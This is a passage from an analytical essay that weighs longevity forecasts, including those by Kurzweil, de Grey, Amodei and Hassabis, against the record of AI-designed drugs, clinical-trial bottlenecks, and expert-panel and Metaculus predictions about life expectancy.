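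Kurzweil's estimates of current progress undermine his forecast more than the missed date does. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and that the rate would pass a full year within a decade. In 2024 he told TIME that people were getting back about four months for each year they lived. By his own figures, progress slowed when he had expected it to more than double. Both figures also overstate the gains in the countries with the highest life expectancy, which were about three months a year in 2001 and are now closer to two.

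De Grey's predicted date moved 12 years later between 2004 and 2011, then hardly changed for a decade. Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on the Longevity Leaders Conference* attributes a slightly earlier date around 2019 to his growing optimism, based on increasing evidence that different kinds of damage affect one another, so that repairing one would reduce the others. His foundation's first mouse study gave little sign of this. Since setting up the foundation in 2022, he has estimated that the first treatments to add a few decades of healthy life are 12 to 15 years away, according to Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years or More*. He has given the same range for an even chance of escape velocity. Counted from 2026, that would be 2038 to 2041.

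De Grey usually gives a probability along with the date. He once put the wait at 20 to 25 years in an interview with an actuarial magazine, but added that "nobody has the faintest idea how long it's going to take", according to Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*. His claim about mice is the easiest to judge. He expected a full set of repairs to work in them by 2014, but as of 2026 nobody has tested a full set.

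Some forecasts are almost impossible to check. After Google co-founder Larry Page funded the ageing-research company Calico in 2013, de Grey often said that the first person to live to 1,000 was probably already alive, according to National Geographic. This can be shown to be false only after everyone alive at the time has died, which will be well after 2100.

### The mistakes that recur

Most of the successful forecasts came true late, often by decades. Darwin and Harris expected really effective appetite-suppressing drugs for severe obesity by the late 1980s, with use for milder cases to follow. Semaglutide, which reduced deaths in the SELECT trial, won FDA approval for obesity in 2021, more than 30 years later. A person who was 50 in 1988 was 83 by then, and for someone hoping to benefit personally, an error of 30 years can matter as much as being wrong altogether.

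Forecasters have also been better at predicting which problems medicine would solve than how. The cardiovascular panel made this kind of mistake over scans and heart rhythm, as did Braunwald in his second forecast in 1977, that drugs would reduce sudden cardiac deaths by 1990. Some drugs helped, but those designed to suppress irregular heartbeats killed patients, and a device, the implanted defibrillator, became the main protection for people at high risk. This is a reason to give more weight to a broad forecast, such as "something will slow ageing by 2060", than to one that depends on telomeres or another single approach.

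Errors about the size of the benefit matter most for lifespan, and they were worst when people predicted a break with the past. In 2000 a group of American actuaries made a Delphi forecast for 2010. *Delphi Study 2000* (Wolzenski, 2013) found that they did best when they predicted modest change or a continuing trend and worst when a trend changed direction. They expected health care to take 16.6% of American national income, up from 13.6% in the mid-1990s, but it took 17.9%. According to Wolzenski's *Back to the Futurism*, their forecast of falling death rates was among the most accurate, and their worst error was failing to foresee how far deaths from AIDS would fall.

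The AIDS example shows that surprises can also be good. Lists of expected breakthroughs leave out advances nobody thought of, so they understate progress as well as overstating it. Extending a trend in death rates avoids this problem because past declines already include the effects of many inventions that no one had predicted. That may be why extrapolation has forecast life expectancy fairly well, while the demographers who set ceilings on it were usually too pessimistic.

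Selection bias affects all of these records. People remember bold forecasts and reprint funny ones, such as the RAND panel's intelligent apes for menial work, but they are unlikely to reprint a 1964 prediction that life expectancy would rise by a few years. Forecasters also choose which of their successes to advertise. Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. A critic who checked a different list of his predictions found that 7% were accurate. The two scorers used different standards for success as well as different lists.

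Nobody has yet brought human ageing under control, so every forecast that someone would do so by a date now past has failed. Those forecasts would have failed whether a treatment arrives in 2035 or in 2300. In 1902, a year before the Wright brothers' first flight, every expired prediction of powered flight had failed too. A long list of missed dates is a good reason to distrust the methods that produced them, especially when the same person keeps moving the date, but it is little help in estimating how far away success is.

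Forecasts of intermediate steps are more useful because they turn out right or wrong sooner. Someone who expects large gains by 2060 should also be able to say what will happen first in mice, dogs and human trials, and roughly when. De Grey's 2004 timetable was already failing on its intermediate steps by 2014, ten years before its date for people.

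## Whether AI will speed up biology and medicine

The usual figures for lags and failure rates in drug development come from decades when people did nearly all the thinking. Some AI researchers expect that to change soon, and if it does, those figures will be a poor guide to the future. The most detailed case is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei's company sells AI, which is a reason for caution, but he trained as a biophysicist and states his assumptions clearly enough for others to test.

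### Why Amodei expects a century of progress in ten years

Amodei's forecast counts time from the day "powerful AI" first exists. By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In 2024 he thought such a system could exist as early as 2026.

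Amodei doesn't expect an advanced AI system to transform the world overnight. Extra intelligence helps only until something else limits progress, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force with no spare planes. He lists five possible limits: the speed of the physical world, data, the complexity of the problem, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. In biology the first three matter most. Cells can take days to grow, and animal experiments take months. Data are plentiful but often poor. When Amodei worked on measuring proteins in biological samples, the results often didn't show which cells a protein came from.

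He still expects a huge acceleration, because he thinks a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He counts about one a year, mostly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, the gene editor CRISPR and messenger RNA vaccines. He argues that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and they often came from small projects that few people thought promising. Most don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once. At ten times the current rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten years.

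Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Researchers can't work out those results by reasoning alone.

CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. Biologists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. The first paper, in 1987, described only odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium. Researchers linked such sequences to viruses in 2005, after they had sequenced many more genomes, and experiments in 2007 showed that the sequences protect bacteria from infection. Emmanuelle Charpentier's group found a missing component in 2011, and she and Jennifer Doudna published the editing method a year later. Better thinking might have saved most of the five years after 2007, but probably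 not the eighteen before 2005, because the data did not exist yet. If other discoveries followed the same course, a tenfold speed-up would need much faster data collection as well as more intelligence.

### What Amodei expects for lifespan

Amodei's list of what the compressed century would bring includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infections, preventing Alzheimer's disease, and cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more. He supports the cancer forecast by noting that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall 87% in a century. A 95% fall would take 148 years, which is more progress than he expects AI to compress.

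He also expects human lifespan to double to about 150 years, because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century and a second doubling would continue the trend. He grants that slowing ageing will take different methods from preventing childhood deaths, but he expects smooth trends to continue even when their causes change. Oeppen and Vaupel's data on the longest-lived countries give him some support, since life expectancy in those countries kept rising after the gains shifted from the young to the old.

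But that record rose in a straight line, by 0.243 years per calendar year, rather than doubling at regular intervals. A century of progress would add 24 years at that pace, or about 17 at the recent pace of a couple of months a year. Even if AI delivered all of it by the late 2030s, life expectancy in the leading countries would be somewhere between 100 and 110. Under the Gompertz law, raising the average from 80 to 150 would require either death rates to fall about 430-fold at every adult age or the risk of death after 40 to double every 27 years instead of every eight. The forecast of 150 therefore depends on a breakthrough against ageing itself, which speeding up past trends can't supply.

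Amodei gives two biological reasons to think such a breakthrough is possible. Some turtles live 200 years, and drugs have raised the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but they are poor evidence that a drug could make an adult human live as long. The rat figure is higher than the Interventions Testing Program's best results in mice, and gains have tended to shrink in longer-lived animals.

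He is more convincing when he guesses that research most needs a biomarker of ageing that stays reliable when researchers use it as a target. Today's ageing clocks have not met that standard. He also admits in a footnote that humanity might double its lifespan within his five to ten years without knowing it, because no study would have run long enough. He thinks most people now alive might reach escape velocity once lifespans reach 150, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

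### Hassabis, and what both men have said since

Hassabis makes a broader claim with less supporting argument. In an April 2025 television interview, quoted in AIM Research's *DeepMind Says AI Is the Microscope of the Future*, he saw "a good chance we could cure many diseases, or prevent them entirely", perhaps within a decade. Asked in the same interview about the end of disease, a much stronger forecast, he said that it was within reach, perhaps within a decade or so. By June 2026, Nickson (2026), in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, was introducing him as someone who believes that AI will help cure every disease within a decade.

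Demis Hassabis cites AlphaFold as evidence that AI can speed up biology. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and now has over three million users, according to Fortune (2026). He is trying to repeat that success in drug design at Isomorphic Labs, which he founded inside Google's parent company in 2021. He believes that moving the work from the lab to computer simulation could make drug discovery 1,000 times more efficient.

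Hassabis's own timetable makes the end of disease within a decade hard to believe. Hvylya reports that he expects a complete drug-design system in five to ten years and regards clinical trials and regulation as the harder step. If the system is ready between 2031 and 2036 and trials take eight years, its first drugs would reach patients between 2039 and 2044. In January 2026 he also moved the target for getting Isomorphic's drugs into trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). Investors still put in another $2.1 billion in May, according to QOSHE's *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’* (2026).

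Amodei has kept his forecast but moved its start slightly later. In January 2025 he repeated it at the World Economic Forum in Davos and expected AI to be better than people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to Data Phoenix's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Predicts AI-Driven Biology Revolution by 2030*. A year later he used the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI would probably arrive if current trends continued for another year or two. The original essay implied that the gains would be complete between about 2031 and 2036. The June 2026 essay implies 2032 to 2038, when today's 40-year-old will be between 46 and 52.

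His view of clinical trials has changed more. In 2024 he thought an excellent drug could get through them in about a year, as the Covid-19 vaccines did. In 2026 he wrote that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system, and that "Without reforms, AI will simply jam or overload this system."

### One fast stage in a slow chain

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, that stage shrinks to 0.4 years and the total to 8.4 years, a saving of 30%. Even if discovery took no time, the drug would still take eight years. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that the part of a program that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole program can run.

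The next table shows what happens if AI also speeds up the later stages. It divides the eight years into 2.8 for the regulator's review and the gaps between trials, 2.2 for Phases 1 and 2, and three for Phase 3. The split is illustrative, but the review and gaps also take about 2.8 years in real programmes.

| What becomes faster | Discovery | Gaps and review | Phases 1 and 2 | Phase 3 | Total years |
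|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3 | 12 |
| Discovery, tenfold | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Gaps and review too, fourfold | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3 | 6.3 |
| All trials too, twofold | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| As above, but a drug against ageing with a six-year Phase 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 6 | 8.2 |

If each generation of drugs takes 12 years, a century allows about eight. Fitting eight into ten years would require each to take about 15 months, which is close to the one-year trials that Amodei assumed in 2024. At 8.4 years each, only one generation fits in ten years. His forecast therefore depends on either very short trials or progress that doesn't need successive generations. He relies on the latter when he says that most major discoveries are independent. That may be true of laboratory tools, but it is doubtful for ageing, where under most plans, including de Grey's,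 doctors would learn from a first imperfect treatment before designing the next.

The same arithmetic weakens forecasts for 2060 much less, because it limits when the first AI-designed treatments can arrive but has little bearing on how many follow. If AI sent ten times as many good drug candidates into trials from 2030, about ten times as many drugs could emerge from 2038, provided companies could find enough patients. Recruitment is already slow, though trials of ageing drugs would have an unusually large pool of eligible people. Waiting eight years would be a serious loss for someone who is 80 now, but not for someone who is 40, who would be 52 in 2038.

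Drug developers also object that speed was never the main problem. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who blogs for *Science*, has argued for years that drugs mostly fail because researchers chose the wrong target or the drug did something unexpected in the body. On this view, finding molecules faster just produces failures faster. Similarly, Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that raising the correlation between a laboratory model's results and patients' results by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

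Scannell's result is also the best argument for optimism. If AI could find better targets or build models that better predict what happens in patients, it would raise success rates as well as speed. Doubling the share of programmes that pass Phase 2, now 28%, would double approvals from the same trials without shortening any of them. *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei from Asimov Press, which publishes essays on biology, calls his vision inspiring but focuses on what would have to improve in the laboratory for it to happen.

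### Which parts of a trial could shrink

Amodei responds to the bottleneck argument by saying that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Under the standard formula for trial size, researchers need about 1,190 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers death rates by 15%. A trial of nearly 13,000 people aged 70 would take six years to reach that number. For a drug that halves death rates, researchers need about 65 deaths, which a trial of 3,000 people the same age would reach in two years.

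This helps with treatments that repair old people, whose risk of death would drop soon afterwards, but not much with treatments that slow ageing. If a drug lengthened the doubling time of the death rate from eight years to ten, a patient's risk of death would be only about 3% lower after two years and 10% lower after six. Designing the drug more intelligently would not make that difference appear sooner. Researchers would need to measure something other than deaths, most obviously a validated biomarker.

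In 2026 Amodei listed other steps that AI might replace or shorten. Computer models could predict how the body absorbs a drug and which doses to test. Predictions of toxicity could make some animal studies unnecessary. Trials could use "synthetic control arms", in which records of similar past patients replace part of the placebo group. All of these are proposals, and the last is risky because comparisons of this kind gave conflicting answers about metformin.

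Regulators have started to change some rules. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to phase out animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs, in favour of computer models and human tissue grown in the laboratory. That year it also introduced vouchers, promising decisions on selected drugs within one or two months instead of ten to twelve. After KJ Muldoon's treatment, its leaders proposed a route to approval for treatments tailored to very rare mutations, which would rely on evidence from a handful of patients and a well-understood cause. In February 2026 they said that one large trial, supported by other evidence, would normally be enough for approval, instead of the two that companies had often run.

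The vouchers could shorten the path to approval by most of a year. The single-trial rule saves more money than time, because companies usually ran their two trials side by side. The route for rare mutations depends on knowing the exact cause of a disease, and researchers disagree about what causes ageing. None of these changes shortens the part of a trial spent waiting for old people to fall ill or die.

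### How AI-designed drugs have done

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). "Discovered or designed by AI" is a loose label, since a company may use AI to choose the target, design the molecule, or both. The table lists three of the most advanced candidates.

| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Stage in late 2026 |
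|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped choose a molecule for a known target | Under FDA review |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3, main results expected in October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody against a known target | Phase 3, main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib has the best results so far. In its two main trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. It also cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients, compared with 14% for Sotyktu, the existing drug of its type. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027.

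How much credit AI deserves is less clear. The biotechnology company Nimbus found the drug by combining machine learning with simulations of how molecules fit the target protein, and assessed more than 13,000 compounds. The software company Schrödinger also worked on the design, according to Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*. Peter Tummino, who heads research at Nimbus, rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug" for a compound his company identified in 2020.

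The drug's history fits the bottleneck argument well. Nimbus had worked on this target for about a decade when its Phase 2 trial succeeded in 2022, according to BioPharma Dive. Getting from the chosen compound to the FDA's decision will have taken about seven years, even though doctors can see within 16 weeks whether a drug works for this disease.

Rentosertib is a better test of AI, because Insilico's software proposed both the molecule and its target, a protein that nobody had linked to scarring. Insilico says it went from the target to a molecule ready for animal safety tests in about 18 months, and to human trials in less than 30, which is fast. Phase 1 began early in 2022. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received the drug in Phase 3, which will follow about 320 people in China for a year. If all goes well, a lead investigator expects approval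 three to four years after Phase 3 began. The whole process would then take about ten and a half years, with two and a half for discovery and eight for trials. AI would have saved only about a year and a half of the 12-year path, all in discovery.

The drug may well work. In a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients, the amount of air that people could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo. But the researchers split the patients into four groups, so each average comes from about 18 people, and many drugs with promising results in trials this small have failed later.

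Other drug candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). BenevolentAI's eczema drug failed to relieve symptoms in a Phase 2 trial in 2023.

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the first overall count of how AI-discovered drugs had done in clinical trials, in *Drug Discovery Today*. Of the 24 molecules that had completed Phase 1, 21 (88%) had succeeded, a rate far above the 47% that Chancellor found for all drugs. Four of ten had succeeded in Phase 2. If those rates held and drugs succeeded at the usual rates in later stages, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs entering trials would win approval, compared with 6.7% of all drugs.

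The Phase 1 advantage is too large to be luck, though some of it may come from small companies continuing with drugs that a large one would have dropped. It suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that people tolerate. In Phase 2, the harder test, four successes in ten drugs are no evidence of an advantage, because at the ordinary success rate of 28%, chance alone would produce at least that many about 30% of the time. Bilodeau, writing two years later, also reports better results in Phase 1 and doubts that the advantage will last.

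None of the three leading drugs aims at ageing directly, but Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, has long been interested in ageing and argues for choosing targets involved in both ageing and a particular disease. A company can then seek approval for the disease in a normal trial and collect data on ageing from the same patients. Insilico collected such data by running six ageing clocks on patients in its rentosertib trial. This approach is probably the strongest practical case that AI could help extend lifespan soon, because it avoids a separate ageing trial, which nobody wants to fund. Researchers would still have to work out whether any improvement on the clocks came from slower ageing or from healthier lungs.

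### AI in the laboratory and simulated cells

In February 2025 Google tested an AI "co-scientist" on a question from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent about ten years working out how a family of virus-like DNA elements spreads between species of bacteria, and had not yet published the answer. The system ranked the same explanation first within two days. This comparison somewhat overstates the system's achievement, because an earlier paper by the team contained part of the answer, and the team had spent most of the ten years on the experiments needed to show that the explanation was right.

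AI can also run experiments when each one is quick. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory to find cheaper ways of making proteins with machinery extracted from cells. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40%. Each test takes a day or so and the robots can run thousands at once, whereas an experiment on old mice takes about two years however many robots are available.

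Simulations could in principle avoid the wait for biological experiments. In 2012 a Stanford group led by Markus Covert simulated a whole bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. Human cells have about 20,000, so researchers now train AI models on measurements of gene activity and hope they will learn how cells respond to drugs. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested several such models on an apparently easy task, predicting the effects of altering two genes at once. None did better than adding the effects of altering each gene alone.

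More data may fix that. In the same year the company Tahoe Therapeutics released measurements from about 100 million cells exposed to some 1,100 drugs, a much larger dataset than any before it. But those were cancer cells in dishes. A simulation useful for ageing would have to predict how organs change over decades, and almost no experiments have followed people for that long.

### Why mathematics moved first

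Mathematics shows how fast a field can advance when intelligence is its bottleneck. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, the analyst djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a full year, so the pace was about 16 times the old record. That exceeds the tenfold acceleration Amodei forecast for biology and should make people slower to dismiss his forecast as absurd.

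A mathematician or a proof-checking program can check a proof without waiting for a physical experiment. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches, discard the failures with little effort, and build on a success the same day. A drug candidate is tested once in a few hundred patients, and the results come years later. Both fields have famous old problems, but the information needed to solve the mathematical ones was already available.

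AI has had one success in biology that resembles its successes in mathematics. AlphaFold worked because it had roughly 170,000 protein structures to learn from, which experimenters had determined over about 50 years, and because judges could test its predictions against new, unpublished structures. AI could solve other problems that have large, clean data sets and a quick test. One is designing a molecule to fit a known protein, which may be why AI-designed drugs do well in Phase 1 trials.

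No wave of new medicines has followed the wave of proofs, but that is not yet evidence against Amodei. A drug that AI designed in the summer of 2026 would still be in animal tests, so the number of approvals will be a poor measure of these systems until the 2030s. Earlier signs of progress would be higher success rates in Phase 2 trials, or a model that correctly predicts trial results before the trials finish.

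Some of the long-term data needed to study ageing already exists. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, stored samples of their blood and has recorded their illnesses and deaths ever since. AI could search such data in days for early signs of long life. But, as with the ageing clocks, researchers would still have to change such a sign in living people and see whether those people lived longer.

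## What surveys, forecasting platforms and bets say now

Most groups that forecast lifespan now base their answers largely on what they expect from AI. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, asked its standing panel on the future of AI to forecast US period life expectancy in 2100, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress, up from 79 now.

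American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, and the panel was forecasting the next 77 years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects less than half of that gain, which would leave Americans in 2100 living about a year longer than the Japanese do today. Rapid progress would add 16 years, or 0.21 years per year. That is slower than the 0.243 years per year that Oeppen and Vaupel found in record female life expectancy since 1840, and far short of Amodei's doubling to 150. It would still be a large achievement, since under the Gompertz law death rates would have to fall by three-quarters at every adult age.

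Some panellists thought AI would reduce the main causes of death in ways that all Americans could afford, while many expected richer people to gain more. Others pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer than Americans, so the United States could gain years just by catching up. The panel reasoned similarly about tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress, but many forecasters doubted that new drugs would soon reduce deaths much, because poverty and weak health systems cause many of them.

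These experts mostly know about AI and economics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts in an earlier survey: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It lists no separate group of doctors or biologists. Ageing researchers are the obvious people to ask, but the best-known recent survey of them was about theory. Vadim Gladyshev and colleagues questioned about 100 scientists around a 2022 conference and found no agreement on what ageing is, what causes it or when it begins. Scientists who disagree on those questions would probably also give very different dates for treating ageing.

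A median also doesn't show how likely forecasters think extreme outcomes are. Someone who sees a 60% chance that Americans will live to 88 on average and a 40% chance that they will live to 150 has a median of 88. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 95 therefore doesn't mean the panel ruled out radical life extension.

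The panel has thought rapid AI progress fairly unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute first presented this figure as a probability, then changed the wording after readers objected that a guess about other people's answers is not the same as a probability of rapid progress. If it were a probability, and anything short of rapid counted as slow, the weighted average of the panel's two answers for 2100 would be about 87.

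That may be too cautious. The experts answered in 2025, before the wave of AI results in mathematics, which is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight. Those results are much weaker evidence about whether 95 is the right answer for that scenario, because mathematics, unlike medicine, doesn't depend on clinical trials.

### Dates from the Metaculus crowd

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events. It combines the answers into a community forecast, giving recent ones more weight. Its main question on this subject, *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021), defines escape velocity as a "sustained increase of life expectancy of at least 1", meaning one year per calendar year. In late October 2025 the median date from 142 forecasters was May 2054.

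The Metaculus date had moved from February 2058 in October 2024 to September 2052 that December and September 2050 in autumn 2025, a few weeks before it moved back to 2054. Only three people joined between December 2024 and October 2025, so most of the movement came from existing forecasters changing their minds or from the extra weight Metaculus gives recent answers.

The median date moves easily because the forecasters are so unsure. In December 2024 they put a 25% chance on a date before March 2037, 25% on one after 2151, and 15.8% on one after 2499. They don't seem to know whether escape velocity is 15 years away or several centuries. With so little probability on any one year, a shift of two or three percentage points can move the median by several years.

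The table gives the community forecast on five related questions.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a country will gain a year of life expectancy per year | May 2054 | 142 | October 2025 |
| When lifespans will rise faster than 0.75 years per year | September 2063 | 72 | June 2026 |
| Whether treatments for healthy adults will add 25 years to average lifespan by 2067 | 53% | 107 | June 2026 |
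| Whether radical life extension will be widely available five years after general AI | 53% | 98 | June 2026 |
| Whether someone born before 2001 will live to 150 | 28% | about 1,600 | June 2026 |

The forecast for 2067 is bolder than it looks, because adding 25 years to average lifespan would mean cutting death rates by about 89% at every adult age under the Gompertz law. A treatment that arrived in 2055 would have only 12 years of results by the deadline. Metaculus' *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend* (2020) stood at 58% in June 2025, so its forecasters have become slightly less hopeful since then.

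The forecast for life extension after general AI (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, has changed much more. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024) stood at 46% in October 2024, 35% in January 2025, 65% in October 2025 and 53% in June 2026. The number of forecasters rose from 49 to 88 between January and October 2025, so newcomers may account for much of the rise in that period. No experiment on ageing in those months would justify a jump of 30 percentage points.

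If trials and approval take the usual eight years, even a treatment that AI designed on its first day would miss the five-year deadline. An answer above 50% makes sense only if forecasters expect much shorter trials, or expect people to take such treatments without waiting for approval.

On Metaculus' question *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity*, forecasters put the probability at 90% in January 2025 and 92% that autumn. Artificial superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at virtually everything. Under the question's original test, a therapy would achieve escape velocity if more than half of the 70-year-olds who took it within five years of its development were alive 50 years later, so confirming success would take half a century. The crowd's dates for longer lives therefore depend mostly on when it expects AI to arrive,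 with a guess about biology added.

### Why the smaller gain has the later date

Life expectancy can't rise by a full year per year without also rising by more than 0.75, so the smaller gain should come first or at the same time. But forecasters expect it about nine years after the larger one. In autumn 2025, when the gap was eight years, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will biological lifespans increase faster than 0.75 years per year?* (2020) was June 2062.

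The wording explains part of the gap. The escape velocity question requires only one country to reach the threshold. The title of the other question mentions no country, so a forecaster could reasonably think of the whole world, which might take longer to gain 0.75 years of life expectancy per year than the leading country would take to gain one year per year.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the 0.75-year forecast isn't later throughout. Its middle half ran from February 2056 to 2086 in autumn 2025, while the middle half for escape velocity ran from 2037 to 2151 in December 2024. The people answering the 0.75-year question therefore thought an early date much less likely and a very late date somewhat less likely. They seem to be a different group with much more confidence in their dates. The group is also only half as large, and it stayed at 72 people from autumn 2025 to June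 2026.

Another forecast supports the earlier date. On Metaculus' *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019), the median forecast from 104 forecasters was that a country would reach a life expectancy of 100 for both sexes together in April 2062. The leading countries are now at about 84. If they keep gaining two months a year until 2052 and then gain a full year annually, they reach 100 around 2064. If they keep gaining two months a year until 2062 and then gain nine months a year, they reach it around 2075.

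The forecast about living to 150 is harder to reconcile with the rest. Suppose a country reached escape velocity in 2054 and stayed there. Someone born in 2000 would be 54, and their yearly risk of death would stay at about 0.34%. About 72% of such people would still be alive in 2150. If escape velocity began in 2080 instead, about one in ten would be. A crowd that gives an even chance of sustained escape velocity by the mid-2050s should therefore give at least an even chance that somebody born before 2001 will reach 150. But the crowd on Metaculus' *Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?* gave 29% in January 2025, and its forecast has hardly moved since.

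The simpler explanation for the contradiction may be that different groups answered the two questions, though forecasters could also avoid it by assuming that "sustained" means only a few years. About 1,600 people have answered the question about 150, more than ten times as many as answered the one about escape velocity. People who seek out the more obscure question are probably more enthusiastic about life extension than the average user. If so, the larger, more cautious group better represents Metaculus users as a whole.

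Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *Will longevity escape velocity follow the development of effective life extending therapies?* stood at 43% among 69 forecasters, yet forecasts on the main question implied an 84% chance of escape velocity before 2500. Unless "follow" means within a set number of years, forecasters asked to imagine a first successful treatment were less confident of escape velocity than those asked only for a date.

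### A hundred-year tournament and play-money markets

In 2022 Metaculus ran a tournament on 30 measures of human progress from the website Our World in Data. One question, Metaculus' *What will the population-weighted average life expectancy at birth be* (2022), was about the G7, a group of seven large rich economies. Forecasters gave figures for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. The tournament was open to the public, and nearly 20 professional forecasters also took part. The professionals were all among the most accurate 2% of the site's users, and at least ten of them answered each question they were given. Metaculus reported that they expected people to live much longer by 2122, especially in the G7, because of escape velocity.

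Because the same people forecast near and distant years, their early answers can be checked. But predicting life expectancy in 2025 mostly meant judging how quickly countries would recover from the pandemic, and doing that well is little evidence of skill in predicting 2122. Metaculus offered $8,000 in prizes for accurate one-year forecasts and another $8,000 for accurate three-year ones. For later years it paid only for good comments, so forecasters had no financial reason to get 2122 right. Metaculus also noted that its users consider possibilities such as an AI takeoff, which most institutions leave out, so its forecasts tend to be less conservative.

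On Manifold, where people bet play money, *What will be the life expectancy in the USA in 2050?* has an expected value of 91.7 years, from 26 traders. That is nearly as high as the expert panel's figure for 2100 with rapid AI. Part of the difference from the panel's forecasts is that Manifold reports an average, which a few extreme possibilities can pull upwards. Another Manifold market, *Will US life expectancy in 2050 be 100 or above?*, stands at 26%. A 26% chance of 110 and a 74% chance of 85 would average 91.5, even though 85 is the likelier result.

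Long-dated markets are weak evidence. A trader who thinks 26% is far too high must tie up play money for more than 20 years to profit, so almost nobody has a reason to correct the price. On Manifold's *Will one person currently alive reach longevity escape velocity?* (2023), 51 traders gave a 48% chance, but the question's creator wrote it to start a discussion at a conference and warned that the criteria were vague.

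### Why official projections are so much lower

The United Nations' 2024 projections put world life expectancy at 77.4 years in 2054, about four years above today's level. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle expects healthy life expectancy worldwide to rise from 64.8 years in 2022 to 67.4 in 2050. It forecasts an American life expectancy of 80.4 years in 2050, 11 years below Manifold's forecast.

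These organisations start from how fast death rates have fallen and make assumptions about how long the fall will continue. There are no past death rates for people taking a drug that slows ageing. To include such a drug, a statistician would have to choose when it arrives, how well it works and how many people take it, then defend those choices to a finance ministry planning pensions. Leaving it out is easier to justify, even if the statistician thinks such a drug is likely.

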